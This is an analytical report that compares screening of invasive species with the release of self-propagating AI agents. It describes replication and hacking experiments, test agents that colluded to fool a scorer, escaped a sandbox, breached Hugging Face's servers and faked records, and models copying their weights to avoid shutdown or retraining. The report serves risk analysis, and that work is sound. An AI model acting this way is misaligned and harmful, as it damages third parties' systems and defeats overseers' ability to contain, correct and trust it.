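# Lessons from invasive species screening for releasing self-propagating AI agents

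## What does releasing a self-propagating AI agent have in common with introducing a species?

An invasive species is an organism that people have moved outside its native range and that has since established itself and spread widely. People moved some of these species by accident, for instance in ships' ballast water, and others on purpose, as crops, pets or garden plants. Countries that import live plants and animals have spent decades learning to judge which species will spread, how long the damage takes to show, and when removal is still affordable.

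AI developers now face a similar decision. An AI agent is an AI model joined to tools, memory and instructions so that it can act over many steps without a person directing each one. A self-propagating agent can create more running agents that can also propagate, either by copying itself or by acquiring the resources to start others. Researchers have begun to measure how much of this current agents can do. Releasing such an agent is roughly like importing a plant, because both may keep multiplying without further action by whoever released them.

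### The stages of an invasion

Botanists used to describe invasions by the barriers a plant has to get past, while zoologists described them by the status an animal population has reached. In *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions*, Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues merged the two schemes into four stages: transport, introduction, establishment and spread. The six barriers along the way are geography, captivity or cultivation, survival, reproduction, dispersal, and the environment of each new place. The glossary entry *invasion stages* from IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the science of biodiversity, has the same stages and barriers.

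The cane toad went through all four stages in Australia. In the 1930s, according to Discover's *Detective Dogs, Toads, and Artificial Intelligence Can Help Control Invasive Species*, a man brought about 100 toads there from Hawaii (transport) and released them, hoping they would eat crop-ruining insects (introduction). The toads survived and bred until the population no longer depended on new arrivals (establishment). Then they multiplied and moved outward (spread), and they now number roughly 200 million, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Invasive Species*. The toads are poisonous, so they harmed native predators that tried to eat them. When transport and introduction don't need to be distinguished, "introduction" covers both and means that people have moved a species beyond its native range.

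Captivity is the one barrier that people build. Most house plants have crossed a border but never reach the open environment. A fence or hedge can hold a species for as long as somebody maintains it, though Blackburn and colleagues think the barrier is probably lower for cultivated species than for captive ones. Many organisms, including plants, fungi and invertebrates that arrive unnoticed, never face this barrier.

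Establishment is a property of a population. Individual animals can survive and even breed in a new place while the population dies out, because its long-run average growth rate is below zero. For this reason, botanists and zoologists tend to require several generations before they call a species established. A later introduction can succeed where an earlier one failed, and Blackburn and colleagues cite starlings in New York and pines in the South African fynbos as examples. Most species never reach the end of the sequence, and a few that spread widely collapse afterwards.

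Many accounts add impact as a fifth stage. Blackburn and colleagues leave it out because a species can do damage without an established population; their example is a single fox that got onto Garden Island in Western Australia. Definitions of "invasive" also differ on whether to include impact. Musseau, Bernard-Verdier and colleagues (2024) note in *A conceptual classification scheme of invasion science* that the Convention on Biological Diversity counts a species as invasive only if it threatens biological diversity, whereas other definitions require only that it spreads. They avoid the word in their own categories and separate "establishment and spread" from "impact".

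### What an agent consists of, and what it would mean to copy one

The core of an agent is a trained model, a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The agent also has tools for taking actions (a browser, a command line, perhaps a payment account), a memory of what it has done so far, and written instructions that set its role and aims.

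These parts differ enormously in size. The March 2026 debate post *Personality Self-Replicators* examines OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. The text files that make one OpenClaw agent different from another come to about 50 kilobytes, while the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte, some twenty million times as much. The text is trivial to copy, but moving the weights of a leading commercial model is hard, partly because of their size and partly because some companies have begun to guard against it.

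Definitions of self-replication differ on what must be copied. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires a complete working replica, with weights, application code and runtime environment all set up on other machines without human supervision. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) more loosely requires the ability to create copies, spread across computing infrastructure and adapt to obstacles without human help. Under the first definition, an agent that copies only its 50 kilobytes of text has not replicated. That seems too strict for this report, because the result is still another running agent, which may be able to start another.

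An agent can propagate by running a copy of its weights on a new machine. It can also leave its own weights behind and start an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) on machines it has acquired. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes both possibilities for an "AI worm", which might carry its weights along or download them again from a public hub. Security at the developer's data centre matters a great deal if the weights have to be stolen first, but hardly at all if they are already public.

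An agent can also multiply without holding any model weights. It can buy access to a model that a company hosts, or misuse somebody else's access, so that the company's machines run the model for each new copy. It can also pass on its instructions and memory while the model stays where it is. In practice these two usually go together. In a harmless example from *Personality Self-Replicators*, a user called Alice tells her agent to copy itself, and while she sleeps it uses her account to rent a server, puts its files there and starts a second instance. Both instances query the same outside model. In replies to readers, the post's author distinguishes this kind of replication by the agent's lack of control over any model, and expects the difference to fade as open models improve.

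An agent's copy may run on a different model from its parent. In *Persona self-replication experiment*, from April 2026, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to support a persona that had circulated in online communities. They then had the persona direct its own transfer to an unmodified GPT-4o, and after that to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model from a different family. Both transfers worked, and the original had trouble telling the copy from itself. That last test is weak because it relies on the persona's own judgement. People also set up the whole experiment. Still, the transfers make it hard to treat the weights file as the agent's whole identity.

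### Three kinds of release

The word "release" covers at least three acts, and they leave the developer with very different amounts of control.

A company that offers a hosted agent keeps the weights on its own machines and lets users reach the agent over the internet, so it can switch the agent off. The agent is contained like a plant in a greenhouse or an animal in a fenced paddock, but it can still affect systems far outside the company's own. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) stresses that the agents' weights never left OpenAI's computers, so someone could eventually have cut the power to the hardware. But someone would first have had to know about the break-in, and the agents had reached Hugging Face's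 networks without any human's knowledge or approval. Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) classes the episode as breaking out and breaking in, which have happened, and treats full escape as a separate category that was still hypothetical in October 2026.

Publishing a model's weights is a different act, because the publisher cannot recall them. The closest biological comparison is probably a packet of seed. A weights file does nothing until somebody supplies a machine, tools and instructions, so publication alone does not release an agent. But it means the developer cannot stop any agent later built on that model by cutting off the service.

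Another case is an agent that someone equips with money or accounts. Whether its model is hosted or open, it can obtain more computing power without asking permission. *Personality Self-Replicators* lists experiments in which agents try to fund themselves through prediction markets, gig work, job applications and newly issued crypto tokens. Many of these attempts fail and some succeed. The post also mentions a developer who wants to build self-replicating agents and release them, so introductions can be deliberate as well as accidental.

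The post describes several ways to stop an agent of this last sort. Hosting services can close the server, model providers can refuse the queries, financial firms can freeze the funds, and security researchers can exploit flaws in the agent's software. Each works in the easy cases, but an agent can switch providers, and tokens may be easier to issue than to shut down. The post therefore estimates that stopping an agent could be anywhere from "simple" to "very difficult", and the hardest case is an agent that runs an open model on a distributed network nobody controls. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) likewise notes that there is no single off switch for agents that leave the infrastructure they started on.

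### Matching the stages

| Stage | Cane toad | AI agent | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Journey from Hawaii | Movement of weights or instruction files to new machines | Loose: a model has no native range |
| Introduction | Release in Australia | Opening a hosted agent to users, publishing weights, handing over money or accounts; or an escape from testing | Well defined, with a date if deliberate |
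| Establishment | Breeding without new arrivals | Agents start enough successors to make up for shutdowns, with no person launching more | Well defined, given a rule for what counts as one agent |
| Spread | Growth to about 200 million | Copies on more machines, with more providers, on other models | Loose: no map and no natural measure of distance |
| Impact | Poisoned native predators | Break-ins, fraud, computing power used at others' expense | Well defined, and separate from the other stages |

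The row on establishment is the most useful. A population of agents grows if each agent starts, on average, more than one working successor before it stops, and dwindles if each starts fewer than one. This is a form of the growth-rate condition that ecologists use, and recent work such as *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) treats agents as populations in this way. A laboratory demonstration in which an agent copies itself once therefore doesn't show whether such agents would establish themselves.

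The comparison with species is weakest when we try to count agents. One set of weights can serve thousands of agents at once, and one persona can move between models. *Personality Self-Replicators* acknowledges that its replicators would have no sharp boundaries between "species" and could split and combine freely. Whether a population of agents has doubled depends on whether we count weights files, running instances or lineages of instructions, and these counts could move in different directions.

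The comparison works less well for spread. Nearby places tend to resemble each other, so a plant meets less familiar conditions the farther it spreads. Differences between computers don't follow physical distance in this way. A television box may differ more from the laptop beside it than that laptop does from one on another continent. The barriers to an agent would be unfamiliar hardware, identity checks and security software, and nobody has mapped them.

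As for impact, the attack on Hugging Face is comparable to the fox on Garden Island, because the agents did their damage with no established population and no copy of their weights outside OpenAI. Estimating that an agent is unlikely to establish itself therefore doesn't show that it is harmless.

### Who has made the comparison

The idea predates the agents. The World Economic Forum's *AI weeds* (2018), an essay by the diplomat Joelle Jenny, grew out of a scenario she had written for that year's *Global Risks Report*. Jenny imagined simple programs that tidy up computer systems. One sensible step at a time, people who mean no harm let them work across domains, hide from antivirus software, copy themselves and rewrite their own routines. With all these permissions, the programs replicate with variation and slowly clog the internet, the way weeds take over an old building. The essay offered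 no evidence that this would happen. Its account of accumulating permissions has held up well, but its programs get out of control through evolution, whereas the agents of 2026 got out while working on tasks.

Others have compared AI to invasive species for different purposes. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks said that AIs "could be thought of as an invasive species" in the long run, meaning that market competition would favour them over human workers (quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *In Darwinian twist, AI could go Terminator and gain upper hand*, 2023). The law article *Agents in a Tangled Bank* proposes regulating agents as parts of an ecosystem, and Stone and Stone's *Python Hunting* (2026) draws on the law on Burmese pythons in Florida. In the press, Perrigo made the comparison in response to the Hugging Face attack in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (2026),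 and TechRadar used it in reporting on a study of AI systems that could evolve, in *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*.

Ortutay (2026) reports in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that some researchers think talk of "rogue" AI wrongly treats software as a person. Vishal Misra, a professor of computing, told her that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the test environments were badly secured. He may well be right, but the objection has less force against this comparison than against most, because species such as the cane toad in Australia can invade without any motive. *Personality Self-Replicators* argues similarly that whether an agent's personality is "fake" matters as little as whether a chain letter is true.

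The same post describes computer viruses as the closer analogy, and they probably are for how an agent spreads between machines. But they are a poor guide to the decision about release, because people who write viruses seldom weigh a public benefit against a risk. Plant importers and AI developers both weigh the two. Importers also have a long record of how past introductions turned out, which developers lack.

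Some lessons from species introductions carry over to AI agents more readily than others. The arithmetic of screening for a rare outcome applies to anything that might be screened. The share of imported plants that become weeds partly reflects which plants people chose to import, and it can't be applied directly to software. Most of the interesting lessons fall between these two and carry over only under certain conditions. For example, small releases of a species often die out, but this would apply to agents only if they, too, do worse when there are few of them.

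## How far can AI agents already spread on their own?

By October 2026, AI agents had completed nearly every step of self-replication in laboratory tests, mostly on machines that researchers had made easy to break into. Outside tests, they had broken into real servers in the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had reported a population of agents that sustained itself without people launching more agents.

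Most of the tests measure what an agent can do when told to copy itself. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* calls this capability and distinguishes it from propensity, which is whether an agent would try unprompted.

### Tests in which the agent already had access

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of tests covering four groups of skills needed for replication: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of where they are stored, setting the model up on new computers, and keeping it there. According to the summary in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. This is a generous standard, because a 50% chance over ten independent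 attempts requires only about a 7% chance on each. The institute also scored the skills separately rather than in one sequence, where a single failure could have ended the run.

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole sequence in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). They gave 32 models the same general-purpose agent software and told each one to replicate itself onto a second device, without explaining how. Each model had ten trials, and a trial counted as a success only if a separate copy was running and answering queries at the end. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion.

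The two "devices" in the Fudan test were isolated compartments on one physical server, and the agent already had access to the second. The test therefore covers copying but not breaking into another device. Pan and colleagues mainly chose open models, because a copy that depends on a company's hosted model isn't really separate from the original.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* covers 13 newer models, the largest open one having a trillion parameters. Version 1.5, from February 2026, adds a scenario in which the agent is repeatedly threatened with termination while it has the chance to replicate. The test therefore partly measures whether agents will try to replicate, as well as whether they can. In a similar test in 2025, Zhang and colleagues put agents under operational pressure and gave them access to a cluster of computers. More than half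 of the models attempted to replicate.

### Copying onto machines the agent has to break into

In May 2026 the AI safety group Palisade Research combined hacking and self-replication in its tests. In those tests, reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, an agent had to find a flaw in a web application, take control of the server behind it, copy a model and agent software onto that server, and get the copy to answer queries. The table shows the results for the first target machine.

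| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Success, leaving out refusals | Success over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
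| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

The rise from 6% to 81% took nine months and is too large to be chance in small samples. But Claude installed Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, instead of copying itself, because Claude's weights are on Anthropic's servers, where the agent can't reach them. The new agent was much weaker than the original and succeeded at the same task only 19% of the time. Of the agents in the table, only those running Qwen copied their own weights.

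Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight and produced a working copy in two. This older model could already break into these easy targets, and later models improved at setting up the copy. In the terms of invasion biology, the agents in the failed runs reached new ground but did not get past the survival barrier.

Palisade's researchers also tested whether the copies could make further copies. In a chain of machines that each had a different flaw, Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19% at the first machine to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. These rates, too, exclude runs in which the model refused. At the third machine it refused in 327 of 421 runs, so only about 1% of all runs there produced a working copy. In most of these experiments, the researchers' own software restarted the agent at each step.

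One chain ran without that help. The researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave a single prompt to a Qwen3.6-27B agent on the first. The agent broke into the second machine, copied itself there and passed the prompt on. The copies did the same until one was running on the fourth machine. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped the chain. They had chosen the machines and arranged for each copy to find the next machine at a known address, so the agents never had to search for targets.

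### Cheap household devices

Palisade's agents needed servers with expensive graphics chips. Zhou and Freeman, at Anthropic, tried much cheaper hardware. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes how they bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter model across them, since no single box had enough memory to hold it. The model ran at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, according to *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026). At that speed, an agent needs about three days to produce 100,000 tokens of reasoning and commands. Zhou and Freeman expect a population of such agents to take days to double.

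People had set up the model on those boxes. In a separate experiment, the two researchers put an AI worm on one of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices and told it to spread to the others. An agent running GLM-5.2, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report says the agent installed a model with 8 billion parameters, so here too the offspring ran on a weaker model than the parent.

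Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. One with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Zhou and Freeman extrapolate that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. This estimate concerns success in a simplified test. The researchers had left an access port on the target devices open without a password, and Saxton reports that they therefore regard their results as an upper bound. He also quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

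Nolan reports that when agents left notes for later copies, the success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A lineage of agents can therefore become better at spreading with no change in its weights, and an early measurement of how well an agent spreads may underestimate how well its descendants spread.

### The attack on Hugging Face

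The attack on Hugging Face began in a test but shows what agents have done outside one. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of skill at exploiting software flaws. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, describes what followed. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they shared a service for downloading software and found a way to leave messages on it. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, mostly about how to fool the automated scorer. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised in their reasoning that this was outside their task but joined in anyway.

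According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the worker processes behind Hugging Face's dataset service between 11 and 13 July. They also gained administrator access to one cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had several warnings before this. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about ExploitGym agents, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in the software service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board by the next evening.

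Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected. It found evidence that the attackers were probably its own agents only on 20 July, after an alarm about something else the agents were doing. The attack had ended a week earlier. Many of the agents had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face had cut off the rest on 13 July. OpenAI disabled the evaluation on 20 July and reported the whole family of models shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July, nine days after disabling the evaluation, it found one more version still running on its own computers.

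The agents did not form a self-sustaining population. They came from batches that OpenAI had launched, the model stayed on OpenAI's machines, and activity dropped when the batches ended. This resembles an animal population that persists only while new animals keep arriving.

The material the agents left behind did last. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model came across keys and code from the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator access to the software service. These agents did not descend from the first group in any useful sense, but they could continue its work. Similarly, a weed can grow back from seed in the soil after somebody has pulled up the last plant.

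This account warrants some caution because OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation. According to Fortune (2026), the investigation covered the events of 7 to 13 July, so information about what happened before and after comes largely from OpenAI. METR also had to rely on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. In about 7% of these, the agents under investigation had faked parts of the record, though only on a small scale.

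Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, calls the episode the clearest warning shot so far, while Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, blames companies that give agents hacking tools and leave them running unwatched for days. Newport is surely right about the negligence, but an agent that escapes through negligence has still escaped, so any estimate of the chance of escape has to account for how carefully companies contain their agents.

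### How much the sceptics' objections take away

Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert, compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly". Palisade's researchers concede much of this. Each target had a single, simple flaw and none of the usual defences, such as firewalls and intrusion detection, and each stored its login details where real web applications rarely keep them. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, wrote on X that Anthropic's experiment was "engineered to succeed", according to Nolan. The success rates in both studies are therefore weak evidence of how agents would fare against well-defended machines. Agents did get into Hugging Face's real servers, but that took hundreds of agents and an unreleased model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, so it doesn't show that one Qwen agent could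 do the same.

Model size and cost are harder obstacles to overcome. Nolan reports that some frontier models probably have more than 5 trillion parameters and can run only in data centres. Palisade's 122-billion-parameter model took up 119 gigabytes, so at the same ratio a 5-trillion-parameter model would take up about 5 terabytes. An agent would have to transfer all of that unnoticed and then find enough chips to run it. Smaller models are far easier to run. Qwen3.6-27B needs one data-centre chip, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or about $25 to $50 a day for each copy. An agent that supports itself would have to earn that much for every successor, in addition to its own running costs.

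Stolen computing power matters so much to the argument because an agent doesn't have to pay for it, but cheap devices provide little of it. Kimwolf is a network of more than 2 million hijacked devices, many of them TV boxes. Anthropic estimates, according to 华尔街见闻, that together they could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, with about as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100 chips. Renting 40 such chips would cost $100 to $160 an hour at the prices in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. That saving is too small to justify hijacking 2 million devices, so the network would instead appeal to an agent because no one can switch all the devices off.

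In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts also said that copying an entire model would create suspicious network traffic. Palisade's researchers reply that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models. They add that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder. This is a fair answer for AI companies and cloud providers, but in an ordinary office, a 100-gigabyte transfer to a machine that has never run a model ought to stand out.

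The remaining objection is that Palisade and Anthropic told their agents to spread. The UK AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even as success on its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. However, a few of the agents that Pan and colleagues tested copied themselves without being told to, after learning during an unrelated task that people intended to shut them down. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. In both cases, researchers had arranged the circumstances.

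However, the need for a prompt does little to limit spread. In the chain across four machines, each copy received the original prompt along with the weights, so the researchers needed to give it only once. Anyone who wants to release such an agent can write the same prompt, and the experts who spoke to Live Science worry more about criminals than about agents acting on their own. Whether agents copy themselves unprompted affects how often accidental releases will happen, but it has little bearing on what a lineage does once somebody has started it.

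### Which stages agents have reached

Sourbut's categories fit the stages of an invasion fairly well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got past the captivity barrier when they broke out of containment, and they did harm when they broke into Hugging Face. Full escape, if it means an agent keeps running on hardware its developer cannot reach, also requires transporting a model to that hardware. Agents have transported models in tests, most clearly in Palisade's chain, but there is no known case outside tests.

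A population of agents could in principle also establish itself inside an AI company. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, METR concluded in May 2026 that agents at such companies had the means, motive and opportunity to run small unauthorised deployments.

Nobody has demonstrated establishment, even in a test. Palisade's chain of three successive copies does not show whether each agent would start more than one successor before somebody stopped it. A Qwen3.6-27B agent that succeeds a third of the time needs three attempts per successor on average, or roughly 1.5 to 3 hours if each attempt takes as long as a successful copy. At that rate, it would easily start more than one successor if a defender took ten days to notice it.

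This calculation assumes that another suitable server is always within reach. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* identifies the supply of such servers as the likely bottleneck, because few servers on the open internet have the right chips, and fewer still have flaws that current open models can exploit. Millions of household devices are poorly secured, but the models small enough to run on them cannot yet complete the whole sequence. This limit on small models will probably disappear sooner than the shortage of suitable servers.

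## How often does an introduced species become a pest?

No self-sustaining population of AI agents is known, so there is no record of how often a release leads to one. There is such a record for introduced species, and its best-known summary is the tens rule, the rule that about one species in ten gets through each stage of an invasion. Most tests have contradicted the rule, some by a wide margin, but multiplying the chances at each stage is a sound method.

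### Two versions of the rule

The ecologists Mark Williamson and K. C. Brown proposed the tens rule in 1986, from records of species brought to Britain. *What we know and don't know about invasive vertebrates in Europe* (Jeschke 2011) gives a two-step version, in which about 10 of every 100 introduced species establish themselves and 1 becomes invasive. In 1996, Williamson and Alastair Fitter set out a version with an earlier step, in which about one in ten imported species reaches the wild. Of 1,000 imported species, then, 100 reach the wild, 10 establish themselves and 1 becomes a pest. Williamson counted anything from 5% to 20% as "one in ten", so over three steps the share of imported species that become pests could be anywhere from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 125 and still fit the rule.

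People confuse the versions mainly because "introduced" has two meanings. In the three-step version, an introduced species is already in the wild, but many authors use the word for anything brought into a country. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, a study of organisms released to control weeds, gives the two-step version but starts it from imported organisms. That would mean 1% of imports become pests, ten times the three-step figure.

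The last step is also ambiguous, because "invasive" may or may not imply harm. Jonathan Jeschke and Petr Pyšek therefore test spread and harm separately in their chapter of Jeschke and Heger's *Invasion Biology* (2018). They also object that the 10% figure was never based on a model or theory.

### What the tests found

The rule does worst for vertebrates. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, studied species that people had moved between the two continents. About a quarter of these introduced species went on to spread, whereas the rule predicts one in a hundred over the two steps from introduction to spread. Introduction was the rare event, since people had moved only about 5% of the native vertebrates in either direction.

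*Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* (Jeschke, 2008) analyses introductions worldwide. *Global assessment of establishment success for amphibian and reptile invaders* (Ferreira, Callahan and colleagues, 2012) does the same for those two groups. García-Berthou, Alcaraz and colleagues (2005) studied 123 aquatic species introduced into six European countries.

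| Group | Introduced species that established | Established species that became invasive | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebrates moved between Europe and North America | about 50% | about 50% | Jeschke and Strayer |
| Mammals, worldwide | 79% | 63% | Jeschke (2008) |
| Birds, worldwide | 50% | 34% | Jeschke (2008) |
| Amphibians, worldwide | 67% | – | Ferreira and colleagues |
| Reptiles, worldwide | 62% | – | Ferreira and colleagues |
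| Aquatic species, six European countries | 63% | – | García-Berthou and colleagues |

Multiplying the rates for the two steps gives 50% for mammals and 17% for birds. The amphibian and reptile figures are averages and may be a little high. The underlying records contain 206 successes and 165 failures for amphibians (56% success), and 560 successes and 641 failures for reptiles (47%). Either way, the rate is several times what the rule predicts.

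In *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012) compared six well-known hypotheses and found 74 tests of the tens rule, of which 28% supported it. They counted a result between 5% and 20% as support and anything above 25% as evidence against. They counted a result below 5% only as undecided, so the scoring was, if anything, lenient. Tests on plants and invertebrates supported the rule more often than tests on vertebrates, but no more than half of the tests supported it in any group.

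In 2018 Jeschke and Pyšek pooled 102 tests of the tens rule. On average, 51% of vertebrates passed each stage, compared with 24% of plants and 23% of invertebrates, though the invertebrate figure comes from only eight tests. About a quarter of established species and 16% of all introduced species did significant harm, compared with the 10% and 1% expected under the rule. They suggest replacing it with a 50% rule for vertebrates and a 25% rule for everything else, but admit that the new rules have no more theory behind them than the old one.

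No single percentage fits every place, because the rate depends on the size of the area studied. Jeschke and Pyšek point out that a species brought to both Liechtenstein and the United States is more likely to find somewhere suitable in the larger country. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024), in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, measured this effect with a database of 9,501 established and 2,924 invasive plants. The share of established plants that do harm averaged 17% for countries and 25% for continents. Among well-sampled environments it ranged from 7.2% to 33.8%, with higher rates on islands than on mainlands. NE CASC, the research centre behind the study, proposes a "twenties rule" for the whole world in its summary, *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024). But it puts the average for the northeastern US states and Canadian provinces at 11.1%, and advises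 land managers in areas with low rates to keep assuming one in ten.

### How much do unrecorded failures explain?

Defenders of the rule, including Williamson, reply that many failed introductions go unrecorded, which makes success look more common than it is. Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff (2012), in *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain*, compared records for those two places with an earlier study. They concluded that missing failures, and a tendency to report invasive species more than harmless ones, had inflated the rates for birds. The problem must be worse for small animals imported by accident. *Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* notes that we usually know nothing of failed introductions, and a flatworm that dies in an imported flowerpot is unlikely to be recorded.

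If 50 of 100 recorded bird species established, a true establishment rate of 10% would mean that people had introduced 500 species and that 400 failures went unrecorded, in addition to the 50 on record. For mammals, with 79 successes and 21 failures in every 100 recorded species, 690 failures would be missing, or about 33 for each one on record. Gaps this large are hard to believe, because failed introductions are better documented for mammals and birds than for other groups.

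Plants are different. *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders* (Schmidt and Drake, 2011) used a checklist that includes species that never escaped, which most researchers lack. Of 7,866 ornamental plants cultivated in Hawaii between 1840 and 1999, 5.3% had established themselves in the wild and 1.8% had become weeds. Applied to imported plants, the two-step rule predicts 10% and 1%, which is not far off. The three-step rule predicts 1% and 0.1%, which is much too low. The two-step rule comes close partly by luck, because it overestimates how many plants establish but underestimates how many of those become weeds (a third did, 141 of 420), and the two errors partly cancel.

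Many of those plants had not been in Hawaii for long, so more of them may still establish. Among the 815 first collected there more than 80 years before the end of the records, 31% had established and 11% were weeds. Unrecorded failures probably inflate the 31% too. The checklist gives a date of first collection for only 44% of its species, but those include 375 of the 420 that established. Only 45 of the roughly 4,400 undated species established, or about 1%. Some of the undated plants presumably arrived early and never spread, and the 31% leaves them out.

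Unrecorded failures could therefore explain much of the excess at the establishment step for plants and small invertebrates, and some of it for birds. They explain much less of the excess at the next step, because that calculation includes only species that have established. Botanists may still overlook harmless established plants, but this should matter least in environments with at least 2,000 recorded non-native species, which are the source of Pfadenhauer and Bradley's range of 7.2% to 33.8%.

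The success rate also depends on whether one counts species or attempts. People often introduce the same species repeatedly, and seven independent attempts with a 10% chance each give a 52% chance of at least one success. One in ten attempts could therefore succeed while half of all species eventually established. But the one-in-ten rule doesn't fit birds even when counting attempts. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* cites a global data set in which 744 of 1,466 separate introductions failed, so 49% succeeded. Unrecorded failures could also lower that figure, but it would take more than 5,700 of them to bring it down to 10%.

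### What happens over many releases

Even if the tens rule were right, a country that imports many species would still run a substantial risk of getting a pest. If each release has a chance *p* of producing a pest, and the releases are independent, the chance of at least one pest in *n* releases is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table applies this formula to a process with three steps, each with the same chance of success.

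| Chance of passing each step | Chance of passing all three | At least one pest in 100 releases | At least one pest in 1,000 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 25% | 1 in 64 | 79% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 1 in 8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A fivefold difference at each of the three steps becomes a 125-fold difference at the end, so the result of a cost-benefit calculation for border controls can change completely with the assumed percentage. The lower two rows are illustrations rather than forecasts, because only 7 of the 74 tests in the 2012 review covered the step from import to escape.

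According to *Quantifying levels of biological invasion*, 2,739 of Australia's 26,242 alien plant species are invasive, and botanists expect a further 5,907 to become weeds. If 1 in 1,000 alien species were invasive, there would be about 26 invasive species, and at 1 in 100 there would be about 262. The paper is right that most alien species will do little harm, but land managers still have to deal with the 2,739 invasive ones.

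A count of pests also leaves out how much harm each one does. Jeschke and Pyšek cite a single lineage of chytrid fungus that threatens amphibians worldwide. A country where very few introductions are harmful could still lose most of its frogs to one of them.

### Is there a base rate for AI agents?

The base rate is the share of all candidates, before any testing, that would turn out to be harmful. Anyone who screens AI agents before release needs to estimate it, if only because a test for something rare produces mostly false alarms. One could borrow a figure from biology. In 1993 Philip Regal and Williamson each applied the tens rule to genetically modified organisms, which raised a similar problem because people were about to release something new and had no record of past releases to go by.

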